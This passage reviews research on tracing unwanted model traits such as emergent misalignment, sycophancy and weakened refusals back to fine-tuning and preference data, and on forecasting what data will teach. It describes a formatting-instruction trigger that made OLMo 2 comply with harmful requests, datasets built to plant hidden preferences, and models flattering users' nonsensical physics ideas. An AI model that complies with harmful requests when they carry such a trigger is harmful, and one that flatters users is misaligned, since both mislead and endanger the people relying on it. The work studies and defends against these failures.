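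A developer could avoid this replacement by computing g itself, which takes one backward pass per example. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, did something similar to find harmful examples planted in ordinary data. They compared training and test examples by the gradient at the first token of the response, together with the activation at the end of the prompt. On Qwen2.5-7B, their method had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.997, compared with 0.728 for LESS and 0.116 for an influence function. The gradient may not explain this result, because activations alone can do very well when harmful prompts look different from the rest of the data.

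### Results on four datasets

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA for one pass over each of four datasets. Half the responses in each dataset were benign and half were bad. Depending on the dataset, the bad responses were extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, or wrong solutions to grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. One medical response recommends skipping every third dose of insulin. In one mathematics problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the bad solution gives her May sales as 48 × 2 = 96.

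The researchers ranked the examples by their effect on either evil or sycophancy, removed those at one end of the ranking, retrained the model and had a judge grade its answers. Both gradient methods, Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions, also need test responses. For these, the researchers took the fine-tuned model's answers to the evaluation questions and used the ones with the highest trait grades. Using the top five answers instead of only the top one made little difference.

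| Model and trait | How the methods compared |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, evil | Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Projection beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice but was unreliable on mathematics. |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | Projection difference and Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. |
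| Llama 3.1 8B, evil | Ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use a vector. Insecure code caused no misalignment, so there was nothing to remove. |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | Ordinary influence functions again did worse. Raw projection worked well on opinions and medical advice. |

The appendix shows the sycophancy results in charts and gives only one number, Qwen2.5-7B's score of about 5% before fine-tuning. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this baseline explains why projection difference succeeded, since the method discounts sycophancy the model already shows. That may be right, but at about 5% the model showed little sycophancy to discount.

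Ordinary influence functions might have done better with a different target. The target here was the loss on at most five answers, so it included all the incidental content of those answers. Paulo and colleagues used an average over hundreds of graded answers, which should cancel much of that content. A comparison with their target would show whether a trait vector has a special advantage or whether any target that averages out the wording would work as well. Kowal and colleagues also don't describe a comparison with random removal, so it isn't clear how much of each improvement came from the ranking.

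Other comparisons have mixed results. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee removed half of a dataset that mixed risky financial advice with ordinary chat. The misalignment rate was 2.65% when they chose the examples to remove with a probe and 12.15% when they used EK-FAC. EK-FAC did better in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which rewrote the selected responses instead of removing them. On OLMo 2 1B, rewriting the examples that EK-FAC selected had a stronger effect than rewriting examples chosen by a probe, by gradient similarity or at random. Removing and rewriting may sometimes work best on different examples.

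### Why mathematics mistakes are hard to find

On the mathematics data, raw projection sometimes failed completely to find the examples that made the model evil. The paper is less clear about projection difference. It describes the method in one place as less reliable than influence functions on this kind of data, but elsewhere gives mathematics as a case where projection difference can do well even though raw projection fails.

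The failure of raw projection makes sense, because a wrong answer such as "half of 48 is 96" isn't evil in itself and should activate the evil vector only weakly. Yet Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on wrong solutions makes models more evil. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) builds on that finding and argues that training a model against its own beliefs can cause misalignment. If so, the harm comes from the contrast between the training response and the model's beliefs, which a score based on the response alone can't detect. Projection difference compares the response with what the model would have written, presumably the correct solution, but it measures only the part of the contrast that lies along the evil vector.

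A raw projection could also give high scores to documents that strongly activate a trait's features but would have little effect in training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for human-written documents linked to the features that misalignment training amplifies, such as those for sarcasm and manipulation. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic prompts and responses based on the same content did. The effect therefore seems to depend on the text's format, or its resemblance to an assistant's reply, as well as its content.

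Kowal and colleagues recommend projection when the fine-tuning data resemble the situations in which the trait would appear, and gradient methods when the two are very different. This fits their results, though mathematics is the only dataset on which they say projection clearly fails. Many real datasets mix medical questions with mathematics and code, so a single method may not suit all of the data.

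### Which model each score used

The comparison is confounded because the methods did not all use the same model. Kowal and colleagues computed the two projection scores on the model before fine-tuning. For ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence, they computed gradients on the fine-tuned model and used test answers it had written.

| Score | Model used | Needs test answers |
|---|---|---|
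| Raw projection | Original | No |
| Projection difference | Original | No |
| Concept Influence | Fine-tuned | Yes |
| Ordinary influence function | Fine-tuned | Yes |

The gradient methods may therefore have succeeded on mathematics because gradients capture something that projection misses, or simply because the gradients were computed on a model that had already become more evil. Computing gradients on the original model and projections on the fine-tuned one would help separate these explanations. Kowal and colleagues list a systematic comparison of this kind as future work.

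The derivation doesn't resolve this, because it also starts from the fine-tuned weights. A developer who followed it exactly would generate the natural response with the fine-tuned model, which may already have learned to write like the training data. The difference would then be close to zero for the examples the model had learned best. Using the original model makes more sense for screening, but projection difference as people use it then differs even more from Concept Influence than the table of simplifications suggests.

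The two families also rank examples quite differently. The three scores that use a trait vector generally correlated more with one another than the two projection scores did with ordinary influence functions. Concept Influence, which uses both a vector and gradients, had correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 with ordinary influence functions on every dataset except medical advice. Two methods that ranked every bad example above every good one, but otherwise ordered them at random, would have a rank correlation of 0.75. Correlations around 0.4 therefore suggest that the methods often differ even in which examples they place in the worse half.

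Kowal and colleagues conclude that the families measure fundamentally different kinds of influence. That probably explains part of the disagreement, but noise could also contribute, especially when the target is only a few answers. Repeating the ranking with a different training seed, as Paulo and colleagues did for gradient similarity, would show how consistent each method's rankings are.

### Filtering ordinary conversations

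Half of each dataset in the main experiment was bad, which is unlikely in practice. Kowal and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on OASST1, a public collection of more than 10,000 branching conversations that volunteers wrote and rated, about 2% to 3% of which is toxic. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base on the English part, choosing it over Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which already followed instructions well and would have had less to learn. They then ranked the examples by their estimated contribution to the evil trait, trained new models on only the safest ones and tested instruction following with MTBench, a set of multi-turn conversation tasks.

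| Training data | Evil score, out of 100 | MTBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.5 | 38 |
| All of the English data | about 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% by raw projection | 0.8 | 67 |

Raw projection, the simplest of the four methods, gave the best result. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept more than 10% of the data. It did slightly worse when they kept very little, but the difference was within the error bars.

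The filter removed 1.5 points of the increase in the evil score, which is encouraging, but the whole increase was only 1.8 points on a scale of 100. If an evaluation used 200 answers, three answers graded 100 instead of 0 would account for that 1.5-point reduction. Kowal and colleagues also chose the best model from several methods and several fractions of the data, so its score probably benefits somewhat from luck.

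A good control can make a small change convincing. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a persona direction from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%. Removing a random direction instead gave 4.4%, so the reduction depended on the choice of direction.

Kowal and colleagues don't describe a control model trained on a random 5% of the OASST1 conversations. Such a model would see about a twentieth of the toxic examples and make far fewer updates. It might also have a low evil score, since evil scores generally rose with the amount of data. And if 5% of the data is enough to reach 67 on MTBench, the examples may not need careful selection. The test shows that a developer can discard 95% of this dataset without making the model worse at following instructions, but it doesn't establish how much the projection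 contributed.

The experiment also covered only the evil trait. Sycophancy might be harder to filter from these conversations, because volunteers who rate replies may like agreeable ones but are unlikely to favor malicious ones.

### Shared definitions and shared questions

Methods that use a trait vector may have an advantage in these tests because the vector and the judge often rely on the same definition of the trait. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), for example, a single request to Claude Sonnet 4 produced both the opposing instructions for extracting a vector and the rubric for grading the trait. *PERSONA* also generates the instructions, test questions and rubric from one description. Kowal and colleagues took their evaluation from Chen and colleagues, who also created the vectors, so the vectors and grades rely on closely related definitions.

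If a definition of sycophancy places too much weight on enthusiasm, the vector will give high scores to enthusiastic examples, and removing them will make the model less enthusiastic. The judge will score this as less sycophancy, even if the model still agrees with every false claim users make. Filtering with an influence function aimed at examples of false agreement might reduce sycophancy more but get a worse score from the judge.

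*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* used 20 questions for extraction and a separate 20 for evaluation. Keeping the two sets separate prevents the vector from picking up the topics of the test questions, but it doesn't help if the definition is wrong.

The gradient methods also had an advantage. Their test responses answered the same questions that the researchers used to evaluate the retrained models, and the same judge had selected those responses. Projection did not use these responses. Ordinary influence functions therefore depended on the judge's definition too. Concept Influence had both the vector and the test questions, which may be one reason it did so well on the evil trait.

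It's unclear which advantage was larger. A shared definition can't explain everything, because raw projection had one too and still did poorly on mathematics. Researchers could test this by computing the gradient scores with one set of questions and evaluating the models on another, much as Paulo and colleagues did. They could also have people grade the retrained models with a separately written rubric.

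## Tracing a trait to preference pairs

DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so scoring one response at a time can mislead. A preferred response that fawns teaches a model to fawn only if the rejected one fawns less. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri scored whole pairs. They tested the scores on a fault that had arisen unintentionally in a published model, which is more realistic than a fault planted by researchers. Goodfire is an interpretability company with a commercial interest in such results. It has built tools of this kind into Silico, its platform for model developers, according to its *Predictive Data Debugging*.

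### Scoring a pair

At the first step of DPO, the model is still identical to its frozen copy, and the update follows

(β/2) [∇log π(y₊|x) − ∇log π(y₋|x)]

Whatever the two gradients have in common cancels out. Xiao and Aranguri use a score with the same structure, but with activations, which are cheaper to compute than gradients. They run the model from before DPO on both responses, average the activations over the tokens and subtract:

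d = a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)

This resembles the projection difference, with the rejected response in place of the natural response, so the model doesn't have to generate anything. They then compare d with a behavior vector b, which plays the part of a trait vector:

score = cos(d, b) = d · b / (|d| |b|)

The score is positive when the pair rewards the behavior and negative when the pair penalizes it. The table gives three invented pairs, with b = (0.6, 0.8) as a sycophancy vector.

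| Pair | Accepted | Rejected | Raw projection of accepted response | d · b | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery beats a plain reply | (2.0, 1.5) | (1.0, 0.5) | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.99 |
| Flattery beats nearly equal flattery | (2.0, 1.5) | (2.0, 1.4) | 2.4 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Long flattery beats a short, plain reply | (4.0, 0.5) | (1.0, 0.5) | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.60 |

Raw projection gives the first two pairs the same score, although the second would teach the model almost nothing about flattery. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the difference, so it ranks the second pair above the third, even though the third differs 22 times as much along b. As with gradients, ignoring size keeps unusually large differences from dominating the ranking. But two nearly identical responses can get a high score despite having little effect in training, so a developer might also want to set a minimum length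 for d.

### A safeguard that DPO weakened

The published model, OLMo 2 7B, refused harmful requests after SFT. After DPO on 378,000 pairs, it often complied if the user added an instruction about length, tone or format. For example, both versions always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the SFT version still refused, but the DPO version complied in 95 of 100 samples. The change was larger in OLMo 2 32B.

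To build the behavior vector, Xiao and Aranguri had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and added one to three of 12 handwritten formatting instructions to each. They sampled 100 answers from both versions of the model, with and without the instructions, and had GPT-5-mini grade how harmful the answers were. They kept the 150 requests for which only the DPO version gave harmful answers, and only with the instructions attached. For each request, they ran both versions' answers through the SFT version and subtracted the activations for the SFT answer from the activations for the DPO answer. The average of these 150 differences is b, which they call a probe.

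Adding b to the SFT version's activations made it comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but hardly changed its answers to those without one. The direction therefore seems fairly specific to this behavior. The researchers used this check to choose layer 20 from 11 candidates, and ran it on the same 120 prompts they later used to test the retrained models. Reusing the prompts probably gave the probe only a slight advantage.

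In the highest-scoring training pairs, the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. Most of the prompts in the top five pairs were requests for crude or sexual comedy, and one was for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. The lowest-scoring pairs were the reverse. In one, the accepted response declined to write a sarcastic critique of a children's TV show. Neither the poem nor the critique is dangerous, so the ranking partly separates compliance from refusal rather than harmful answers from harmless ones.

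The researchers compared the probe with two other rankings:

- They had GPT-5-mini grade the toxicity of both responses and ranked the pairs by the difference. Asking it to consider instruction following as well didn't help.
- They adapted LESS by training a LoRA on a random 5% of the pairs, then comparing the DPO gradient of every pair with the gradients of 150 target pairs. These used the same requests as the probe, with a harmful answer as the accepted response.

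LESS and the probe therefore started from the same examples of the behavior, while GPT-5-mini worked from a general description of toxicity.

### Removing pairs, swapping labels and dropping sources

Xiao and Aranguri changed the top pairs in each ranking, repeated DPO from the SFT version and sampled 100 answers to each of the 120 test prompts. The prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and each combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction. The table shows the best results, relative to a model retrained on the unchanged data.

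| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the probe's top 30,000 pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests and a small drop on GSM8K |
| Drop all pairs with a response from four source models | 84% | No significant change on GSM8K |

At 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the data, the probe did better than either alternative, and once built it cost about a tenth as much to run. But at the smallest number of pairs tested, both GPT-5-mini and LESS did better than the probe. This study therefore gives no reason to prefer the probe for removing only a few thousand pairs. GPT-5-mini might also have done better with a more specific question, such as whether the accepted response complies with a harmful request that the rejected one refuses.

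Swapping the labels turns d into −d, so a pair that rewarded compliance now rewards refusal. At the first step of training, this changes the update twice as much as removing the pair would. The effect on behavior can't double, because twice 63% is more than 100%, but one would expect a larger reduction. Swapping is also riskier than removal, because if the accepted response was better for another reason, such as accuracy or clarity, the model learns to prefer the worse one. That may be why performance on GSM8K fell as the researchers swapped more labels.

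The way OLMo 2's developers made the pairs may explain why so many seem mislabeled. They used 20 language models to answer the prompts and had GPT-4o grade the answers against a rubric. They took the best answer as the accepted response and chose the rejected one at random from the rest. If the rubric gave credit for following instructions, a refusal would have lost marks on the prompts with detailed formatting instructions.

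To find the source models most responsible, Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of each model's accepted responses appeared in the top 3,000 pairs. They dropped every pair in which either response came from one of the four models with the highest shares. Each ranking method picked out a different four models. The most effective set to drop came from a variant of the probe that compares a pair with each of the 150 difference vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity.

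The 84% reduction isn't directly comparable with the other two. If the 20 models contributed equally, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs, nearly five times the 30,000 in the other tests. The researchers also tried several sets of models on the same 120 prompts, so the result for the best set is probably a little too high. Dropping four models at random would show how much of the reduction came from choosing the right ones.

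All these results concern refusal, which is easy to trace because refusals look very different from compliant answers. Nobody has yet run the same test on sycophantic answers, which may differ from honest ones by a single sentence.

### Looking for behaviors nobody has named

The probe requires someone to have noticed the behavior first, so Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find behaviors without naming them. They took random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and computed the difference between the DPO and SFT versions' answers to each one. They also computed d for a random sample of training pairs, then measured the cosine similarity between each prompt's difference and each pair's d. Finally, they used a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts that matched similar pairs, and pairs that matched similar prompts.

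One cluster reflected formatting changes, and another reflected wordier greetings. Two others contained harmful requests that the SFT version refused and the DPO version answered. The training pairs rewarded compliance in one of these two clusters and refusal in the other, but the model still became more compliant.

This didn't show that clustering would have uncovered the original problem. The researchers already knew about it, and the clusters mixed requests that carried formatting instructions with ordinary harmful requests. Someone reading them might have concluded that DPO had made the model more compliant in general, without realizing that formatting instructions could trigger the compliance. The researchers don't claim that clustering alone would have been enough. They also don't describe retraining without the pairs in a cluster, which would test whether those pairs caused the change.

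### Scoring pairs before DPO

Both the probe and the clusters use answers that the model gave after DPO, so a developer can use them to diagnose a training run only after it has finished. Computing the pair vectors requires only the SFT version of the model, so a developer who wants to screen pairs before training has to replace only the behavior vector.

A developer could do a pilot run on part of the data or write contrasting responses deliberately. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Goodfire researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write responses with and without traits such as conflict avoidance and overconfidence, then extracted a vector for each trait from the SFT model. A developer could do the same with compliant and refusing answers to harmful requests. But this method works only for traits that someone thinks to check, and few people would have thought to test whether a word limit weakens refusals.

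A third option is to describe every pair with a list of features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers ran the SFT model on both responses and recorded how much more active each feature was on the accepted one. They also grouped the prompts by their own features. For each group of prompts and group of response features, they calculated

Δ = (mean difference on prompts in the group) − (mean difference on all other prompts)

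A strongly negative Δ for refusal features on unsafe prompts means the data discourage refusals where they matter most, while a strongly positive Δ on requests for ordinary advice means the data encourage unnecessary refusals. An average over the whole dataset could miss both problems.

They applied this approach to Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 (2026) published for its OLMo 3 models. They found pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, often ones presented as fiction, and the model they trained on Dolci did become less safe. A related measure predicted well how DPO changed response features in general. Ai2 points out that the researchers could trace the problem to individual examples because it had published both the accepted and the rejected responses. Ai2's account retells Goodfire's findings, though, and isn't an independent replication.

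Grouping the prompts also revealed a narrow kind of sycophancy. Goodfire expected DPO on Dolci to make the model more sycophantic, but found almost no change in its general tests. But the DPO model praised users' profound-sounding or nonsensical ideas about physics, while the SFT model responded to them neutrally. Groups of prompts in this analysis often made up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, so they would barely affect a score averaged over the whole dataset. None of Goodfire's interventions fully removed the sycophancy about physics.

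### What preference data reward

It is also possible to study what a dataset rewards without running the model that a developer plans to train. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, represented each response with a general-purpose text embedding (a vector that summarizes its content) and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. They trained a sparse autoencoder to describe these differences with 32 features, about four of which are active for any given pair. GPT-5 named each feature after reading five pairs in which it was strong, and a smaller model checked the name on 300 others. They then fitted

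Pr(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in length between responses A and B. Including ℓ helps separate a preference for a feature from a preference for longer answers.

They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows how much some features changed a response's chance of winning, in percentage points.

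| Dataset | Feature that helped | Feature that hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Anthropic's human preference data | Advice instead of clarifying questions (+7) | Engaging with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| Community Alignment | Optimism that leaves out criticism (+12) | Emphasis on sustainability (−34) |
| Tülu 3 | Fulfilling requests that break content guidelines (+10) | Very short answers (−34) |

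Combining these datasets could therefore train a model to handle harmful requests in contradictory ways. The Tülu 3 result also fits Goodfire's finding that DPO on Tülu 3 made a model more willing to answer some harmful requests. The two groups used different methods, which makes it more likely that the data caused the problem.

These are correlations, and a model may learn the wrong lesson from them. Annotators for Community Alignment probably objected to irrelevant mentions of sustainability rather than to the subject itself. In the examples that Movva and colleagues examined, one response mentioned it even though the user had asked about formal clothes or building a website. A model trained on these votes could learn to avoid the subject even when it is relevant.

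Swapping labels worked here too. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other skills didn't get measurably worse. They didn't use the reward model to train a chatbot, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

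The evidence on sycophancy is limited. The feature closest to it was a critical stance that emphasizes harms and negative consequences, which Movva and colleagues call anti-sycophantic. Reddit users favored this stance, while annotators for Community Alignment disliked it. But a response can criticize an industry or a policy while agreeing with everything the user believes. The embeddings also cover only the responses, so the method can't directly determine whether agreeing with the user was a mistake.

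Adding information about the prompt barely improved predictions on average, but it helped more on Anthropic's dataset, where Min and colleagues searched for sycophantic labels. On that dataset, the 32 features captured only 30% of a reward model's improvement over chance, compared with 93% on Chatbot Arena. The features therefore leave out much of what Anthropic's annotators rewarded, possibly including agreement with mistaken users.

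## Forecasting what a whole dataset will teach

Every dataset has a highest-ranked example, even a dataset that would make the model less sycophantic, so a developer can't use a ranking alone to predict whether training will produce the trait. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a study from the MATS research program, reports that OLMo 3 7B began to validate users' psychotic beliefs after DPO. The researchers scored the preference pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method. The top pair rewarded complying with a request, as expected, but the bottom pair rewarded refusing one, and the ranking doesn't explain why the model learned to comply rather than refuse.

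Opposing examples can cancel each other out. Suppose two datasets of 1,000 replies contain the same 100 fawning ones, each with a projection difference of 2. In the first dataset, the other 900 replies flatter exactly as much as the model would, so the average difference is 0.2. In the second, they are slightly blunter than the model, at −0.5 each, so the average is −0.25. Training on the second dataset would probably make the model less sycophantic, despite the 100 fawning replies.

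A forecast can predict the direction of a change, its rank among other changes, or its size. Influence functions don't help with forecasting because they require a model that has already been fine-tuned, and a developer could simply measure that model's sycophancy.

### Adding the average activation to the original model

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang and colleagues imitate training by altering the original model's activations. They run the model on each of n training examples, record the activations hᵢ at the last token and take the average:

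h̄ = (1/n) Σ hᵢ

They then ask the model test questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?", and add a multiple of this average to its activations a while it answers:

a′ = a + α h̄

They do this at every layer, using that layer's average, and α sets the strength of the change. The forecast is the share of the altered model's answers that show the trait. Steering with a trait vector works the same way, but a trait vector is the difference between two sets of responses. Nothing is subtracted from h̄, so it contains everything the examples have in common, including their language and format as well as any hidden bias.

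The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target. Wang and colleagues built the biased datasets to instill a preference without mentioning it, and the ordinary datasets are controls.

| Target | Before training | After ordinary data | After biased data | Forecast for biased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | No clear change | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | No clear change | 98.4% | 22.0% |
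| UK | 5.4% | No clear change | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| New York | 75.8% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method predicted the right direction of change for three of the four targets. Its forecasts were close to the actual change for pandas and the UK, but 76 points too low for Reagan. The forecast changes all lie between +7 and +13 points, while the actual changes range from −72 to +89. The forecasts are in the right order, but those for Reagan and pandas differ by only 0.2 points, so this is weak evidence that the method can rank effects.

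Ordinary data cut the preference for New York even more than the biased data did, so the fall seems to come from fine-tuning in general and not from anything hidden in the examples. The method forecast no clear change from the ordinary data either, so it missed a fall of 75 points.

### Choosing the coefficient

The choice of α may explain why the method missed these falls. The researchers tried values from 0 to 8 and, according to the paper's main text, used the best result as the forecast. If "best" means closest to the outcome of training, this isn't a forecast, because the outcome has to be known first. The appendix describes a different rule, which is to use the largest α that keeps the model coherent while bringing out the trait as strongly as possible. A developer could apply that rule before training, but because an α of 0 leaves the model unchanged, choosing the strongest expression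 of the trait will never forecast a fall.

The safety results fit the appendix's rule better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 100 harmless instructions unrelated to safety, and the success rate of 200 attack prompts rose from 40.75% to 44.85%. With α at 1, the forecast would have been 46.9%. They instead reported the forecast with α at 2, which was 52.1%. It is further from the measured 44.85%, but it is the highest rate before the model broke down.

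Another safety test suggests that some of the forecast increases have little to do with the data. For 100 harmless instructions that discuss safety, adding the average activation raised the attack success rate from 40.75% to 43.25%, but subtracting it also raised the rate, to 46.0%, so disturbing the model in either direction made it less safe. With the Reagan data, the model named Reagan more often when the average was added and less often when it was subtracted, so there the direction is informative.

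The researchers also tried adding random vectors, which cut the rates for all four targets to between 0.2% and 1.7%. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the data's own average matters, because they evidently didn't choose the coefficient for the random vectors in the same way. If they had, they could have got at least the original model's rates by setting α to 0.

They also counted small changes as no change, using thresholds that varied between models and tasks. This makes the table easier to read but hides how close the ordinary datasets came to causing false alarms. A forecast rise of 7.6 points for the UK would be much less impressive if ordinary data had produced a rise of 5 points.

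Mixed data would be a harder test, and Wang and colleagues leave it to future work. All the examples in a biased dataset came from a model told to love the target, so even a tiny sample revealed the bias. With α at 1, averaging four Reagan examples gave a forecast of 15.6%, and averaging 256 gave 16.6%. If only 5% of the examples were biased, four random examples would include no biased ones 81% of the time. Even the average of the full dataset would contain only a twentieth of the signal. Increasing the coefficient α couldn't make up for this, since the model tended to produce repetitive nonsense once α reached 3.

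As with a trait vector, someone also has to think of the trait first.

### Forecasting which features DPO will amplify

Goodfire advertises that it can forecast the effects of DPO with an R² of 0.9. The figure comes from *Anatomy of Post-Training* and measures something narrower than the ability to forecast traits.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the SFT part of Dolci and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations at layer 24. They then grouped features that tend to be active together. For each preference pair, they scored a group of features as follows:

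u = (share of the group's features active only on the accepted response) − (share active only on the rejected response)

If 3 of 10 features are active only on the accepted response and 1 only on the rejected one, u is 0.2. A group that scores above zero across the data should become more active after DPO. To check this, the researchers sampled answers to Dolci prompts from the model before and after running DPO and measured how much each group's activity changed. The forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes between groups.

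The 0.9 figure is for groups of features in one model trained on one dataset. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training data, so the test doesn't cover effects like emergent misalignment, which appear on prompts unlike the training data. Many of the prominent features concern formatting, stock phrases in refusals and an assistant-like tone. DPO rewards these directly across much of the dataset, so they should be among the easiest effects to forecast.

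R² here measures correlation, so it would be 1 even if every forecast were half the actual change. The method therefore forecasts the direction and rank of changes, but not their size. To forecast size, a developer would need to know from earlier training runs how large a change usually follows a given score.

R² was only 0.58 for effects on particular kinds of prompt, such as the sycophancy about physics. DPO may not noticeably change the model's answers to such rare prompts, even when the pairs consistently reward a feature.

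A sycophancy probe found few clearly sycophantic responses in the preference data outside the physics group. This is consistent with Goodfire's general sycophancy tests, which showed no change after DPO. But scores on those tests were already high after SFT, so the finished model can still be sycophantic even if a forecast correctly predicts that DPO won't make it more so.

### Changing what the data teach

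*Anatomy of Post-Training* also tests ways to prevent the forecast changes, based on a formula for the model that preference training would ideally produce:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / β )

Here r is the reward that the preferences imply, and π₀ is the model before training. Responses become more likely in proportion to the exponential of their reward, so if annotators reward cheerfulness along with accuracy, the model becomes more cheerful. The researchers tried to remove the unwanted part of the reward in four ways:

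- **Filtering** removes examples, or single tokens, that display the trait.
- **Reward shaping** replaces r with r − λs, where s measures the trait in a response, so that responses gain less from displaying it.
- **Steering** adds the trait's direction to the activations during training, as Tang and colleagues did with hallucination.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction to display the trait to the training prompts and removes it after training. The model can then attribute the trait to the instruction.

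They first planted five traits, including cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins, in 5% of the SFT and DPO examples. All four methods could reduce the traits, but filtering tokens worked less well for diffuse traits like cheerfulness than for the goblin habit, which involves specific words.

Reward shaping gave the most consistent results against the naturally occurring loss of refusals, across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It made the models refuse harmful requests more often while keeping much of the accuracy they had gained from DPO. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering on the accepted responses worked poorly and left the models less responsive to the refusal direction. Steering worked better on the rejected responses, from which the models were learning not to refuse.

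Sycophancy was much harder to change. The researchers measured it on physics prompts by having GPT-5.5 grade how much the model praised the user on a scale from 1 to 7. Their best method lowered the average grade, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shaping the reward against sycophancy in general only returned sycophancy to roughly its level after SFT, and pushing harder reduced the model's accuracy without making it less sycophantic. The researchers attribute this to the preference data containing too little sycophancy to work with. These methods change what the data reward, so they may do little about a tendency the model already had before DPO.

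### Ranking changes in values

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* uses activations to forecast how training will change a model's values, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health. The researchers used 43,960 questions that each force an implicit choice between two of 265 values. A judge model labeled which value each answer favored more, and the researchers combined these labels into a rating for each value, much as chess ratings combine the results of games.

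To make a forecast, they extracted a vector v for each value from example responses and calculated

forecast for v = average of v · dᵢ over the training examples

For SFT, v · dᵢ is the projection difference. For DPO, dᵢ is the difference between the accepted and rejected responses, as in Xiao and Aranguri's pair score. The researchers also tried replacing activation differences with gradients or with embeddings from a separate text model.

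They rank the 265 values by their forecasts and compare this with the ranking of the actual changes. They don't treat a positive average as a sign that a value will strengthen, because a value vector may contain some generic component, such as a formal tone, that gives almost any dataset a positive score. Ranking the values this way assumes that projections onto different vectors are comparable. A developer could instead compare several datasets on a single vector, as Runjin Chen and colleagues did, but would first have to train the model on some of those datasets to learn what a given score means.

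Most of the correlations were positive, but the researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive." Activations gave the most consistent results overall and did better than embeddings on DPO, while embeddings did better on SFT. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a short earlier version, Sun, Conmy and Engels reported a rank correlation of 0.741 for DPO on OLMo 3, but they found that most of the change came from the model refusing less, and that their method was probably just detecting this.

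Refusal affects so many values because refusing is often the clearest way to express one. In the test's example responses, a model shows respect for intellectual property by declining the request. If a model refuses less, its responses will therefore seem to show less concern for copyright, trauma and children's safety, and a forecast that is right about refusal will be roughly right about all of these too.

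The researchers wrote a new version of the test with questions and example responses that avoid refusals. Changes in values still correlated, though more weakly, with how strongly each value had been tied to refusal in the original test. Some broader factor, such as general caution, may link these values. The activation forecasts sometimes did better than refusal alone could explain, so they seem to contain other information as well.

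A dataset of buggy code provided the clearest case for using activations. Training on it weakened some of OLMo's safety-related values. The text embeddings failed to forecast this, presumably because they represent the examples as ordinary programming, while forecasts from activations correlated moderately with the actual changes. This fits the idea that the effect of data depends on how the model represents it, but the evidence comes from only one dataset.

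Forecasts from 1% of a dataset were similar to those from all of it, so the method needs little compute. The similarity also suggests that these values were spread widely through the data. But a rare problem would be easy to miss in such a small sample. A group of 260 pairs in Dolci, about the size of the small groups that Goodfire found, would contribute only two or three pairs to a 1% sample.

### Where the average fails

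Further experiments support the idea that opposing examples partly cancel. Training OLMo on all of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, made it safer. Training it on only the half of WildChat that pointed towards safety made it safer still. Training on only the half of a dataset that opposed the overall change produced smaller changes that were harder to forecast. The average therefore helps forecast what a dataset will teach, but doesn't fully explain it.

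One forecast was wrong for Anthropic's preference data on harmlessness. The accepted responses in this dataset are safer than the rejected ones, so the forecast was that OLMo would become safer, but it became less safe. The accepted responses were still much less safe than what OLMo would have written, and DPO apparently made the model more like them. Xiao and Aranguri's pair score also doesn't account for how the accepted responses compare with what the model would have written.

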